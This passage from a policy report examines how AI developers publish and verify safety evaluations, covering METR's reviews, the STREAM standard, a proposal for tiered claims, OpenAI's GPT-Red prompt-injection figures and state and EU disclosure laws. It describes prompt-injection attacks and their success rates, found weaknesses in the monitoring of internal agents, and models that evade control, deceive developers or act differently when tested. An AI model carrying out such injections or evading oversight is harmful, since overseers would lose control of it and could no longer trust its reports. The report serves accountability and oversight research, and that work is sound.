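| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Evaluators in the top two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic says it can require only narrowly defined redactions. For METR's November assessment, a separate project that began earlier, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. The new terms should produce more informative reports, but this depends on how narrowly Anthropic interprets them.

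The lowest tier has a more serious weakness, which is that the company could approve only the favourable reviews and the public would never see the critical ones. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and SecureBio has published a pilot review. But readers could rule it out only if the company announced every review at the start, so that they would notice if one never appeared. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

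Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires evaluators to be independent, meaning they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free use of their models, which it used mostly for data analysis in the November assessment. It also needs the companies' permission to do this kind of work.

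One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid, since few people can do these evaluations and AI companies want to hire them. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It published its criticism anyway, but a company dissatisfied with METR could choose another evaluator.

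Independent reviews also go out of date. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, and readers must rely on OpenAI for information about anything after that date.

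## Reporting standards and graded disclosure

An outside reviewer can read evidence that the public never sees, but the company still has to decide what to put in its public report. Several groups have written standards for these reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society, then proposed a detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons.

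### What the standards ask for

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The ability and threat the test concerns, the scores that would rule the danger in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the answer key, and either who the human graders were and how far they agreed, or which model graded the answers and whether anyone checked it |
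| Getting the best from the model | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and other methods used |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | Who the human comparison group were, how they scored and how testers got good work from them, or why there was no such group and what replaced it |
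| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, the results that would have changed it, forecasts for future models, the time allowed for studying results before release, and any notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Each has a minimum for half credit and a stricter standard for full credit. For example, to get half credit on the criterion about ruling a danger in or out, the developer must say whether a score could be strong evidence either way. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as such evidence and say whether it chose them before or after running the test.

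The information has to be in the developer's own report, even if the test's creators have already published it elsewhere. A developer may omit sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms this in the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test or a dangerous model.

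ISED gives guidance for evaluations of any kind. Evaluators should explain why they ran the test, what sort of user it represents, how they measured the result, which model and settings they used, and how uncertain the result is. They should also disclose their relationship with the developer, for which STREAM has no separate criterion. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes may see sensitive details, and the developer may need a full account of the weaknesses to fix them.

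NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide that the US standards agency released for comment in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators analyse uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and qualify their claims. It also lists the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Results for individual questions are important because outsiders need them to recompute a developer's score, and a developer could meet every STREAM criterion without publishing them.

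*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft for outside evaluators. The network, which includes nine countries and the European Union, asks these evaluators to check automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample. Evaluators who adjust a test as they go should also record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers of that record could tell whether an evaluator had kept adjusting a test until it gave a convenient answer.

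STREAM, ISED's Canadian guidance and the NIST draft all cover the basics of a test (its purpose, method and uncertainty) but leave different gaps. ISED does not ask evaluators which results would have changed their conclusion. The Princeton researchers think the NIST draft focuses too much on average accuracy. They want evaluators to run each task several times and report how much the outcome varies, because a company can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks but not one that fails unpredictably.

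STREAM and the international network's guide both exclude red-teaming, although many claims about safeguards depend on it.

### How well do developers comply?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

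Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partially by at least one company, so each company could improve its reports considerably by copying the others. No company met any of the other seven. None printed a sample question, fully described how it had tried to get the best performance from its model, or stated concretely what would have proved its conclusion wrong.

Details missing from a report can change how readers judge a model. Reed and colleagues added the human scores that Google DeepMind's report had omitted and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had.

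OpenAI's report said that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later ran a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but readers also needed to know that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models.

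All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them. The companies had written their reports before STREAM existed, and the researchers' impression is that reports have become more detailed. But the researchers chose three of the most detailed reports available, so other developers were probably doing worse.

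*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, also found poor reporting across about 100,000 published results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed for a rerun was missing, such as the prompt format or the temperature. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none.

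Some of these gaps may come from the databases that supplied the results, since a developer could have published a setting that a database left out. But readers could rarely fill in a missing setting by comparing sources, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time.

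### The least reproducible claims

None of these standards limits what a company may conclude when it withholds its evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford propose such limits for papers at NeurIPS. They start from a pattern they call an evidential inversion. In most of machine learning, researchers expect more openness about more important results, but with the most advanced models, the more important results are often less open. For example, anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, which matters little to public safety, but hardly anyone can check a company's finding that its model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons, or its overall conclusion that the model is safe enough.

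They argue that this is a failure of measurement as well as of openness, because scientists normally find mistakes in their methods by reproducing results. If the most important tests are also the least reproducible, mistakes in those tests will take the longest to find.

The pattern seems real, but it is partly unavoidable because the most consequential tests are often about weapons, and the material needed to repeat them is dangerous too. The reproducibility ratings are also the paper's own judgments. One of its examples is odd because it lists a withheld prompt set as the typical problem with a refusal rate on HarmBench, although HarmBench's prompts are public. The missing information is more likely to be the grader's instructions, the model version or the reason 94% is good enough.

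When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies published evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative kind of disclosure currently available, yet Anthropic redacted key sections and relied heavily on internal methods.

### Claim inventory, scope statement and three tiers

Under the proposal, authors would list each safety claim in a claim inventory, along with its scope, the evidence needed to evaluate it, how much of that evidence they are willing to share, and any uncertainty that limited access creates. Listing the claims separately prevents a well-documented result from lending credibility to a poorly documented one in the same paper.

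The inventory includes a scope statement with four parts:

- The system tested, which might be an unfinished version, a version trained to refuse less, or the one customers use.
- The environment, such as an offline test or live use.
- The other components present, such as monitoring software or people who review difficult cases.
- The uncertainty, including the grader's error rate, differences between the test and real use, and the possibility that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

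If authors leave this out, readers should treat the claim as limited in scope however much other evidence is public. The authors then assign each claim to one of three tiers, and reviewers can challenge their choice:

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially increase misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, marking rules, data or a substitute, model version, and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
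| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Evidence for a confidential panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary, reasons for redactions and a statement of what the reviewers covered | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons for the restriction | Context or description only |

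Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper's main claim, that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts about weapons, is in the controlled tier. The second claim, that refusals rose from 71% to 94% on a public set of prompts, is in the public tier. The third claim, that 90 days of real use brought no increase in incidents, is in the restricted tier, so it may appear only as background.

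The imaginary panel accepts the main claim with caveats. One is that the judge model's grades differed from the majority human grade on about 8% of 200 sampled answers, and the authors did not allow for this when they compared the result with the threshold. The error matters more when the result is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 10% harmful answers and a measured rate of 5%, the true rate could be as high as 13% if every disagreement were a harmful answer that the judge had missed. The authors' scope statement lists the judge's error rate as "not estimated", so readers would learn about the problem only from the panel.

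### Weakening a claim to match its evidence

In the restricted tier, authors must weaken a claim until the evidence that others can review is enough to support it. This is called right-scaling. Suppose a company writes that its model is "below our threshold for help with chemical weapons" but can't let even a confidential panel see the test. Under the rule, it could report that it ran a test and was reassured by the result, but it could not use the test to argue that the model is below the threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that release is justified.

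The rule limits what a company can ask others to believe on its word alone, even if its secret test is excellent and the result is true. It also gives the company a reason to accept confidential review, because it loses its strongest claim if it refuses.

The rule applies equally to reassurances and warnings, which is harder to defend. A company that reports its own model has crossed a danger threshold is usually acting against its commercial interest. Regulators would be unwise to ignore such a warning just because they couldn't review the test. A sensible exception would let them act cautiously on it while still demanding evidence for claims of safety.

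### Do the tiers fit the reasons for secrecy?

The tiers deal best with the risk of misuse. Experts can examine test questions about weapons in a secure setting, as they already do with classified research and newly discovered software flaws. ISED suggests that the public report then explain how the evaluator built and validated the dataset, perhaps with invented examples. Vishwarupe and colleagues list live tests of whether a model helps with weapons as a case for the restricted tier. But they would also send claims about such help to a government institute with chemical and biological expertise, so companies should rarely need the restricted tier for this reason.

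The tiers are less clear about contamination. A set of harmless mathematics problems creates no misuse, security, privacy or legal risk, so the wording of the public tier implies that its owner should release it, which could ruin the test. Elsewhere, the proposal allows confidential review of large sets of harmless prompts, so this is probably an oversight. Adding contamination to the list of risks would be easy.

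This kind of secrecy can also be temporary. A weapons recipe stays dangerous, but a test's owner can publish the questions after retiring the test. Until then, a trusted body can run the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that evaluates models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

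Trade secrets are harder to handle, as METR's redacted study of Anthropic showed. A biologist can tell whether a test question is dangerous, but a reviewer has no comparable way to judge how much a rival would gain from reading about a company's methods. Under controlled disclosure, someone outside the company has at least seen the evidence, and the proposal requires written reasons for redactions. Reviewers could also insist on publication of details with little commercial value, such as the number of questions, the confidence interval and the grader's error rate.

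Privacy is a good reason to put data in the controlled tier, but companies can often avoid privacy problems by leaving out the sensitive material. Anthropic, for example, could publish its ratings without its Slack messages. Removing names is not always enough, because in a survey of 15 employees, a job title might identify someone.

### Would companies take part, and who would review them?

One objection is that companies would stop submitting safety papers to NeurIPS and publish them on their own websites instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review and already combine public reports, redactions and private sharing. They also argue that readers learn something about a company's claim if the company can't accept even confidential review.

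This reply may be right about research papers, but most companies use a system card or blog post to announce that a model is safe enough to release, and NeurIPS doesn't review those. A company could submit its descriptive results to the conference and save its safety claim for the system card. The proposal would have little direct effect on release decisions unless regulators or customers adopted it too. They could start with the claim inventory and scope statement, which don't require a confidential panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest the same order for NeurIPS, with these two in the first year and a panel in the second.

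Few people are qualified to review this evidence, and many of them have ties to the companies. The proposed panel would have five to seven members with three-year terms. Members would have to withdraw if they had co-written a paper with the authors in the past five years or had recently received funding from the submitting organisation. The body hosting the review would log their access to the evidence. The proposal is inconsistent about who may join. The main text allows only unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes, but an appendix also allows organisations such as METR if no single developer provides most of their funding.

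Strict independence rules make reviewers even scarcer. The panel would review at most five papers a year at first, spending 40 to 60 hours on each. Reviewing 100 papers would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours, or two or three people working full-time for a year. This is affordable, so qualified, independent reviewers are more likely to be in short supply than money. To find more reviewers, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose sharing the work among government institutes, independent evaluators and university laboratories. NeurIPS would assign reviewers so that authors could not pick the most lenient, and would check a sample of reviews for consistency.

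The estimate of 40 to 60 hours is realistic only for a narrow claim. METR had two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they spent roughly 1,100 hours studying the pace of the company's research. A panel with 50 hours could check whether a reported test supports a stated conclusion, but it would have little time to look for evidence the company had left out.

### A worked example: OpenAI's 0.05%

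OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model "fails on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red’s direct prompt injections." GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to produce prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model disobey the people it should follow. The user types a direct injection, while an indirect one is hidden in something the model reads, such as an email.

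STREAM doesn't cover this figure, because it comes from red-teaming and has nothing to do with chemistry or biology. ISED's guidance and the scope statement do apply, and together they suggest the following questions:

| Question | What OpenAI's post discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI test? | GPT-5.6 Sol | The exact version and settings, and whether safeguards outside the model were active |
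| Who attacked it? | GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps separate from the models it releases | The number of attempts and the limits on each one |
| Where did the attacks take place? | Environments held out from training | The number of environments and how far they differ from those used in training |
| What counted as a failure? | In training, each environment had its own definition | The definitions used in this test and the grader's error rate |
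| How did OpenAI calculate the rate? | Average success over all attempts | Results for each environment |
| How certain is the result? | Nothing | A confidence interval |
| Did anyone outside OpenAI check it? | Nothing | An independent review or rerun |

The uncertainty in such a low rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. One success in 2,000 attempts gives 0.05%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.28%. With 500 successes in a million attempts, the range would be about 0.046% to 0.055%. Both ranges assume independent attempts, so the uncertainty would be larger if OpenAI made many attempts in each of a few environments.

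As with jailbreaks, an average doesn't show how failures are spread across environments. A 0.05% chance on every attempt would give an attacker about a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts, but the same average could come from attacks that always succeed in one environment out of 2,000 and always fail in the rest. Results for each environment would distinguish these cases without revealing any of the attacks.

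Another limitation is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6 and to test it. New environments make the test fairer, but the model had still been trained against the same attacker. The post reports a result from human attackers only for the older GPT-5.1, so it doesn't show how well Sol resists attackers other than GPT-Red.

Later figures confirm that the result depends heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its system card on 3 August with a rate of 3.77% for indirect injections against Sol, about 75 times the direct rate of 0.05%. On a different benchmark, described in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), 3.1% of single attempts against Sol succeeded, and 20.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. These figures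 do not contradict the 0.05%, but a reader who knew only that rate would overestimate the model's general resistance to prompt injection.

The model's name is no longer enough to identify the system either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT switched to a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, while the company's coding tool, Codex, kept the July version. The 0.05% figure predates the new version, so it does not describe the Sol that ChatGPT users have had since.

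OpenAI has a good reason not to publish GPT-Red or its successful attacks, because others could use them. Under the Oxford proposal, OpenAI could show them to a confidential panel and publish everything else in the right-hand column of the table. Until someone outside the company has reviewed the evidence, the figure is suitable only for description.

The disclosure supports, at most, the conclusion that in OpenAI's own tests in July 2026, about one in 2,000 direct injection attempts by GPT-Red succeeded against a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model, which is some evidence of progress against this attacker. The one-in-2,000 rate doesn't measure the chance that an attack on a customer's system will succeed. A company that wants the model to read its email would learn more from the 3.77%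 figure, but would still need to test its own system.

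## What the law requires companies to publish

No US state would require OpenAI to publish the details its post on GPT-Red left out. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish summaries of some test results, but not the formula or raw results behind a number. The European Union asks for more detail, but most of it goes to a regulator.

### Which companies and risks the state laws cover

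California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act, but its main duties start in 2028. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all three states.

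All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

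This definition excludes many of the figures that companies publish. A developer doesn't have to report a 94% refusal rate on HarmBench unless it used the rate to assess catastrophic risk. Anthropic's 26% describes how the company works, and no state requires anyone to publish it. Anthropic's assessment that sabotage risk is "very low" is much closer to what the laws cover, because the laws include the risk of models evading control.

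### Frameworks and results

All three laws distinguish a framework, in which a developer describes how it plans to manage catastrophic risk, from the transparency report the developer must publish with each new model.

A large developer must explain in its framework how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, and uses outside assessors. New York requires the description to be "in detail", while California and Illinois require only a description of the company's approach. A framework can meet these requirements without containing any test results. The company must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, which should make it harder to weaken a commitment unnoticed.

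Measurements go in the transparency report, where large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

None of the laws defines "summary". A company might reasonably think it had complied by writing that its model "scored below our threshold on tests of biological weapons knowledge". That statement omits the score, the threshold and the number of questions. California and Illinois encourage developers to match or exceed industry best practice but explicitly do not require it, so following a reporting standard such as STREAM remains voluntary.

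Illinois goes further on format by requiring summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims." This would be useful if companies published scores, model versions and confidence intervals that researchers could load into a spreadsheet, but a vague summary can also be machine-readable.

The companies also have considerable control over when a new report is due. A "substantially modified" model needs one, but each large developer sets out in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, whether it had to publish a new report would have depended largely on its own criteria.

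It is unclear when companies must start publishing transparency reports under the Illinois act. The act gives no separate start date for them, which suggests that they are due from January 2027. But the reports must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until January 2028. This may matter little in practice, because the same companies already need frameworks in California.

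### What only the state sees

The public gets much less information about models that companies use internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency. All three laws exempt the summaries from public records requests.

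According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish risk assessments of internally used models, but that requirement was removed. The confidential summary of these assessments might include evidence such as Anthropic's figure of one blocked agent decision in 47,000. The law does not require the summary to include that figure or the catch rate needed to interpret it.

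Each state must also write an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because developers have to report these incidents, the totals should depend less on what a company wants to publicise. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois (for Illinois, see Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

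The definition of an incident is narrow, though. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An official count of zero would therefore be poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong, because a company could lose control of a model several times in a year without adding to the count, as long as nobody was hurt, the damage was limited and the model did not deceive the company.

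### Redactions, records and false statements

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This rule is the closest the three laws come to requiring companies to keep test data, and it covers only information that a company put in a document and then redacted. A company that redacts the number of questions in a weapons test must keep that number, but if it never included the model's answers in the document, it can delete them without breaching the rule. Nobody could then recompute the score.

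All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This prohibition might not cover Anthropic's miscounting of a missing response in its survey of 15 staff. Even if the survey counted as a statement about catastrophic risk, a state would have to show that one response in 15 was material, and Anthropic could argue that its mistake was reasonable.

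Figures that are true but incomplete would be even harder to challenge. A company could accurately report that a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts without mentioning that an attacker can keep trying. To prove this misleading, a state would need the results for each request, which the company may not have kept.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The laws also forbid smaller frontier developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers face civil penalties for doing so.

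### New York's abandoned replication rule

New York's rule about records was originally much stronger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

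To meet this standard, a company would have needed to record most of what a rerun requires, including the prompts, the model version, the settings and the grader's instructions. It would not have had to publish these records, so outsiders could not have rerun the test whenever they liked. But the records would still have existed if an investigator or a court wanted to check a suspicious result years later.

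The legislature replaced this text before it took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* dates the amendment's adoption to 27 March 2026. The replacement has no replication rule and lowers the maximum penalties, which were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The original ban on false statements covered misleading omissions but applied only if the company acted knowingly. The new ban doesn't mention omissions or require knowledge, and it adds the exception for good faith.

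The preamble to the amended act nevertheless calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The disclosures are mandatory, but they do not seem standardised, because each company chooses its own thresholds, tests and form of summary. California's preamble has the same problem.

### Annual audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, whereas METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates.

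Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the act. The company can make them read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives a redacted copy.

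The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. This description is fair, but a process can work as intended and still produce a bad measurement.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to give every new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to delay release if the model answers more than 20% correctly. The auditor can check that the company asked the questions, that the published result matches its records, and that it followed its rule. The auditor's report doesn't have to cover whether the questions are good or whether 20% is a sensible limit. The auditor might recompute the score to check compliance, but the act does not require this or a rerun of the test.

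The audits could also discourage companies from making precise promises. In all three states, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. A company that promises to ask 200 questions and asks 180 has plainly failed to comply, and it could have avoided most of that risk by promising only "appropriate testing." The Illinois act sets no minimum level of precision, though the vaguest promises may not satisfy its requirement that frameworks describe how thresholds are defined and assessed.

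An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, and it gave auditors two years more to prepare than Illinois does. The final California law does not require audits.

Other governments are considering the idea. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing could prevent a company from hiring an auditor that the government had rejected, but the company could still pick the most lenient of those approved.

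### More detail for a regulator in Europe

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, document their adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

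An annex to the Act requires more than any of the American laws. Developers must describe their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and metrics, in their technical documentation. But they provide this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and Article 55 does not require them to publish it.

Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model, with their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information,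 and only when publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Five examples show what kind of question the company asked, a detail that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three company reports they examined. Five are too few to check the grading, though. If a judge model wrongly graded one answer in ten, five random examples would include no grading mistakes 59% of the time.

The possible fines are much larger than in the United States. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

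| Question | European Union (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the test results? | The AI Office, with at most a summary for the public | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in a machine-readable summary |
| Must the company give the formula? | It must describe its metrics and methods to the AI Office | No | No | No |
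| Must it keep raw results? | The Code asks for records of evaluations and some examples | No | No, since the 2026 amendment | No |
| Must it explain a change in a metric? | To the AI Office, when it updates a report | Only if the framework materially changes | Only if the framework materially changes | Only if the framework materially changes |
| Can anyone outside government rerun the test? | Only evaluators to whom the company gives access | Only with the company's permission | Only with the company's permission | Auditors see records but need not rerun tests |
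| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments concern how a company supervises itself rather than which figures it publishes. A signatory that published a misleading figure could be embarrassed but would face no legal penalty under the accord.

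### How securities regulators treat self-defined figures

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have long reported figures that they define themselves, such as monthly active users or sales per square foot. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed these in *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2020). The guidance does not specify which figures to report, but if a company reports one, the SEC generally expects it to define the figure, explain how it calculates it, and state why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. The SEC also says the company should consider disclosing important estimates and assumptions.

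Under the guidance, a company that changes its method should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affects figures it has already published. If the change is significant enough, the company may need to recalculate the old figures so that investors can compare them with the new ones.

Most of this would transfer easily to AI. For the 26% figure, Anthropic would define a unit of work, explain how it distinguishes AL3 from AL4, and list its assumptions about incomplete records and errors by the judge model. If it later used a newer Claude as the rater, it would disclose the change and, ideally, re-rate the February and August work with the new model, so that readers could tell how much of any rise came from the new rater.

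Even METR would have to improve slightly, since its change log omitted the size of the March 2026 correction.

Anthropic is reportedly preparing to go public, and the guidance would apply directly to any such figure in its filings. A misleading figure could also cost the company more in a prospectus than in a system card, because investors who lose money can sue over a materially misleading prospectus, while the New York and Illinois laws explicitly give private citizens no right to sue.

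Other parts of the securities system would transfer less well. The guidance protects investors, so its test is whether information matters to someone buying shares. A small chance that a model helps someone make a weapon might matter a great deal to the public but have little effect on the share price. The guidance also applies only to figures that a company chooses to report, and a company may prefer to leave out its most worrying safety results.

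Investors can also compare a company's own figures with its audited accounts. If a company claims 100 million subscribers who each pay $10 a month, its accounts should show about $1 billion in monthly revenue. There are no such accounts to check a refusal rate against. The closest substitute would be an outside rerun of the company's test or an independent test, but the state laws don't require either.

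A company can fully explain how it counts users without changing the count, but publishing a full test can ruin the test. A rule for AI would therefore have to treat a test's method, which a company can usually describe, separately from its questions, which the company may need to keep secret.

### Should the law choose the metrics?

A legislature could go beyond disclosure and require every developer to report the same measures. The main advantage would be that people could compare the results. Companies now choose their own tests, attempt limits and graders, and these choices can multiply a score, as Google DeepMind found when it allowed for several attempts on its test of AI research ability. A prescribed method would prevent a company from choosing the more convenient figure. The requirement would also be easier to enforce, since a state can show that a number is missing far more easily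 than prove that a summary is misleading.

The disadvantage of naming methods in law is that they go out of date faster than legislatures can act. Lawmakers who wanted a test of programming ability in 2024 could sensibly have picked SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped reporting in February 2026. Companies would also have a strong reason to train for any test named in a law, so scores could rise without any improvement in safety.

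The state laws already prescribe one measurement, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's legislature expected the threshold to become outdated, so it required the Department of Technology to review the definition of covered models every year. The department must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered, but the law does not require that outsiders be able to verify test results. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays the same until the legislature acts. Several successive benchmarks could become useless in that time.

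Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment. It also asks whether rules centred on disclosure are enough for catastrophic risk. They may not be, since a company can disclose everything about a dangerous model and still release it. The original New York act addressed this by prohibiting the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But a regulator enforcing such a ban would depend even more on reliable measurements.

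The SEC's approach avoids the worst problems with both options. A government could let companies choose their tests but require the same details about each one: the definition, the formula, the model version, the number of tasks and attempts, the uncertainty, and the effect of any change in method. These details would be as relevant to future tests as to current ones. A company could still pick an easy test, but readers would be much more likely to notice. To stop companies from ignoring a danger altogether, the rules could list the dangers that every company must test for and let each company choose its method.

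New York may be able to do some of this without another law. Its new office can adopt rules to implement the act, and could start by defining "summary". It can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency.
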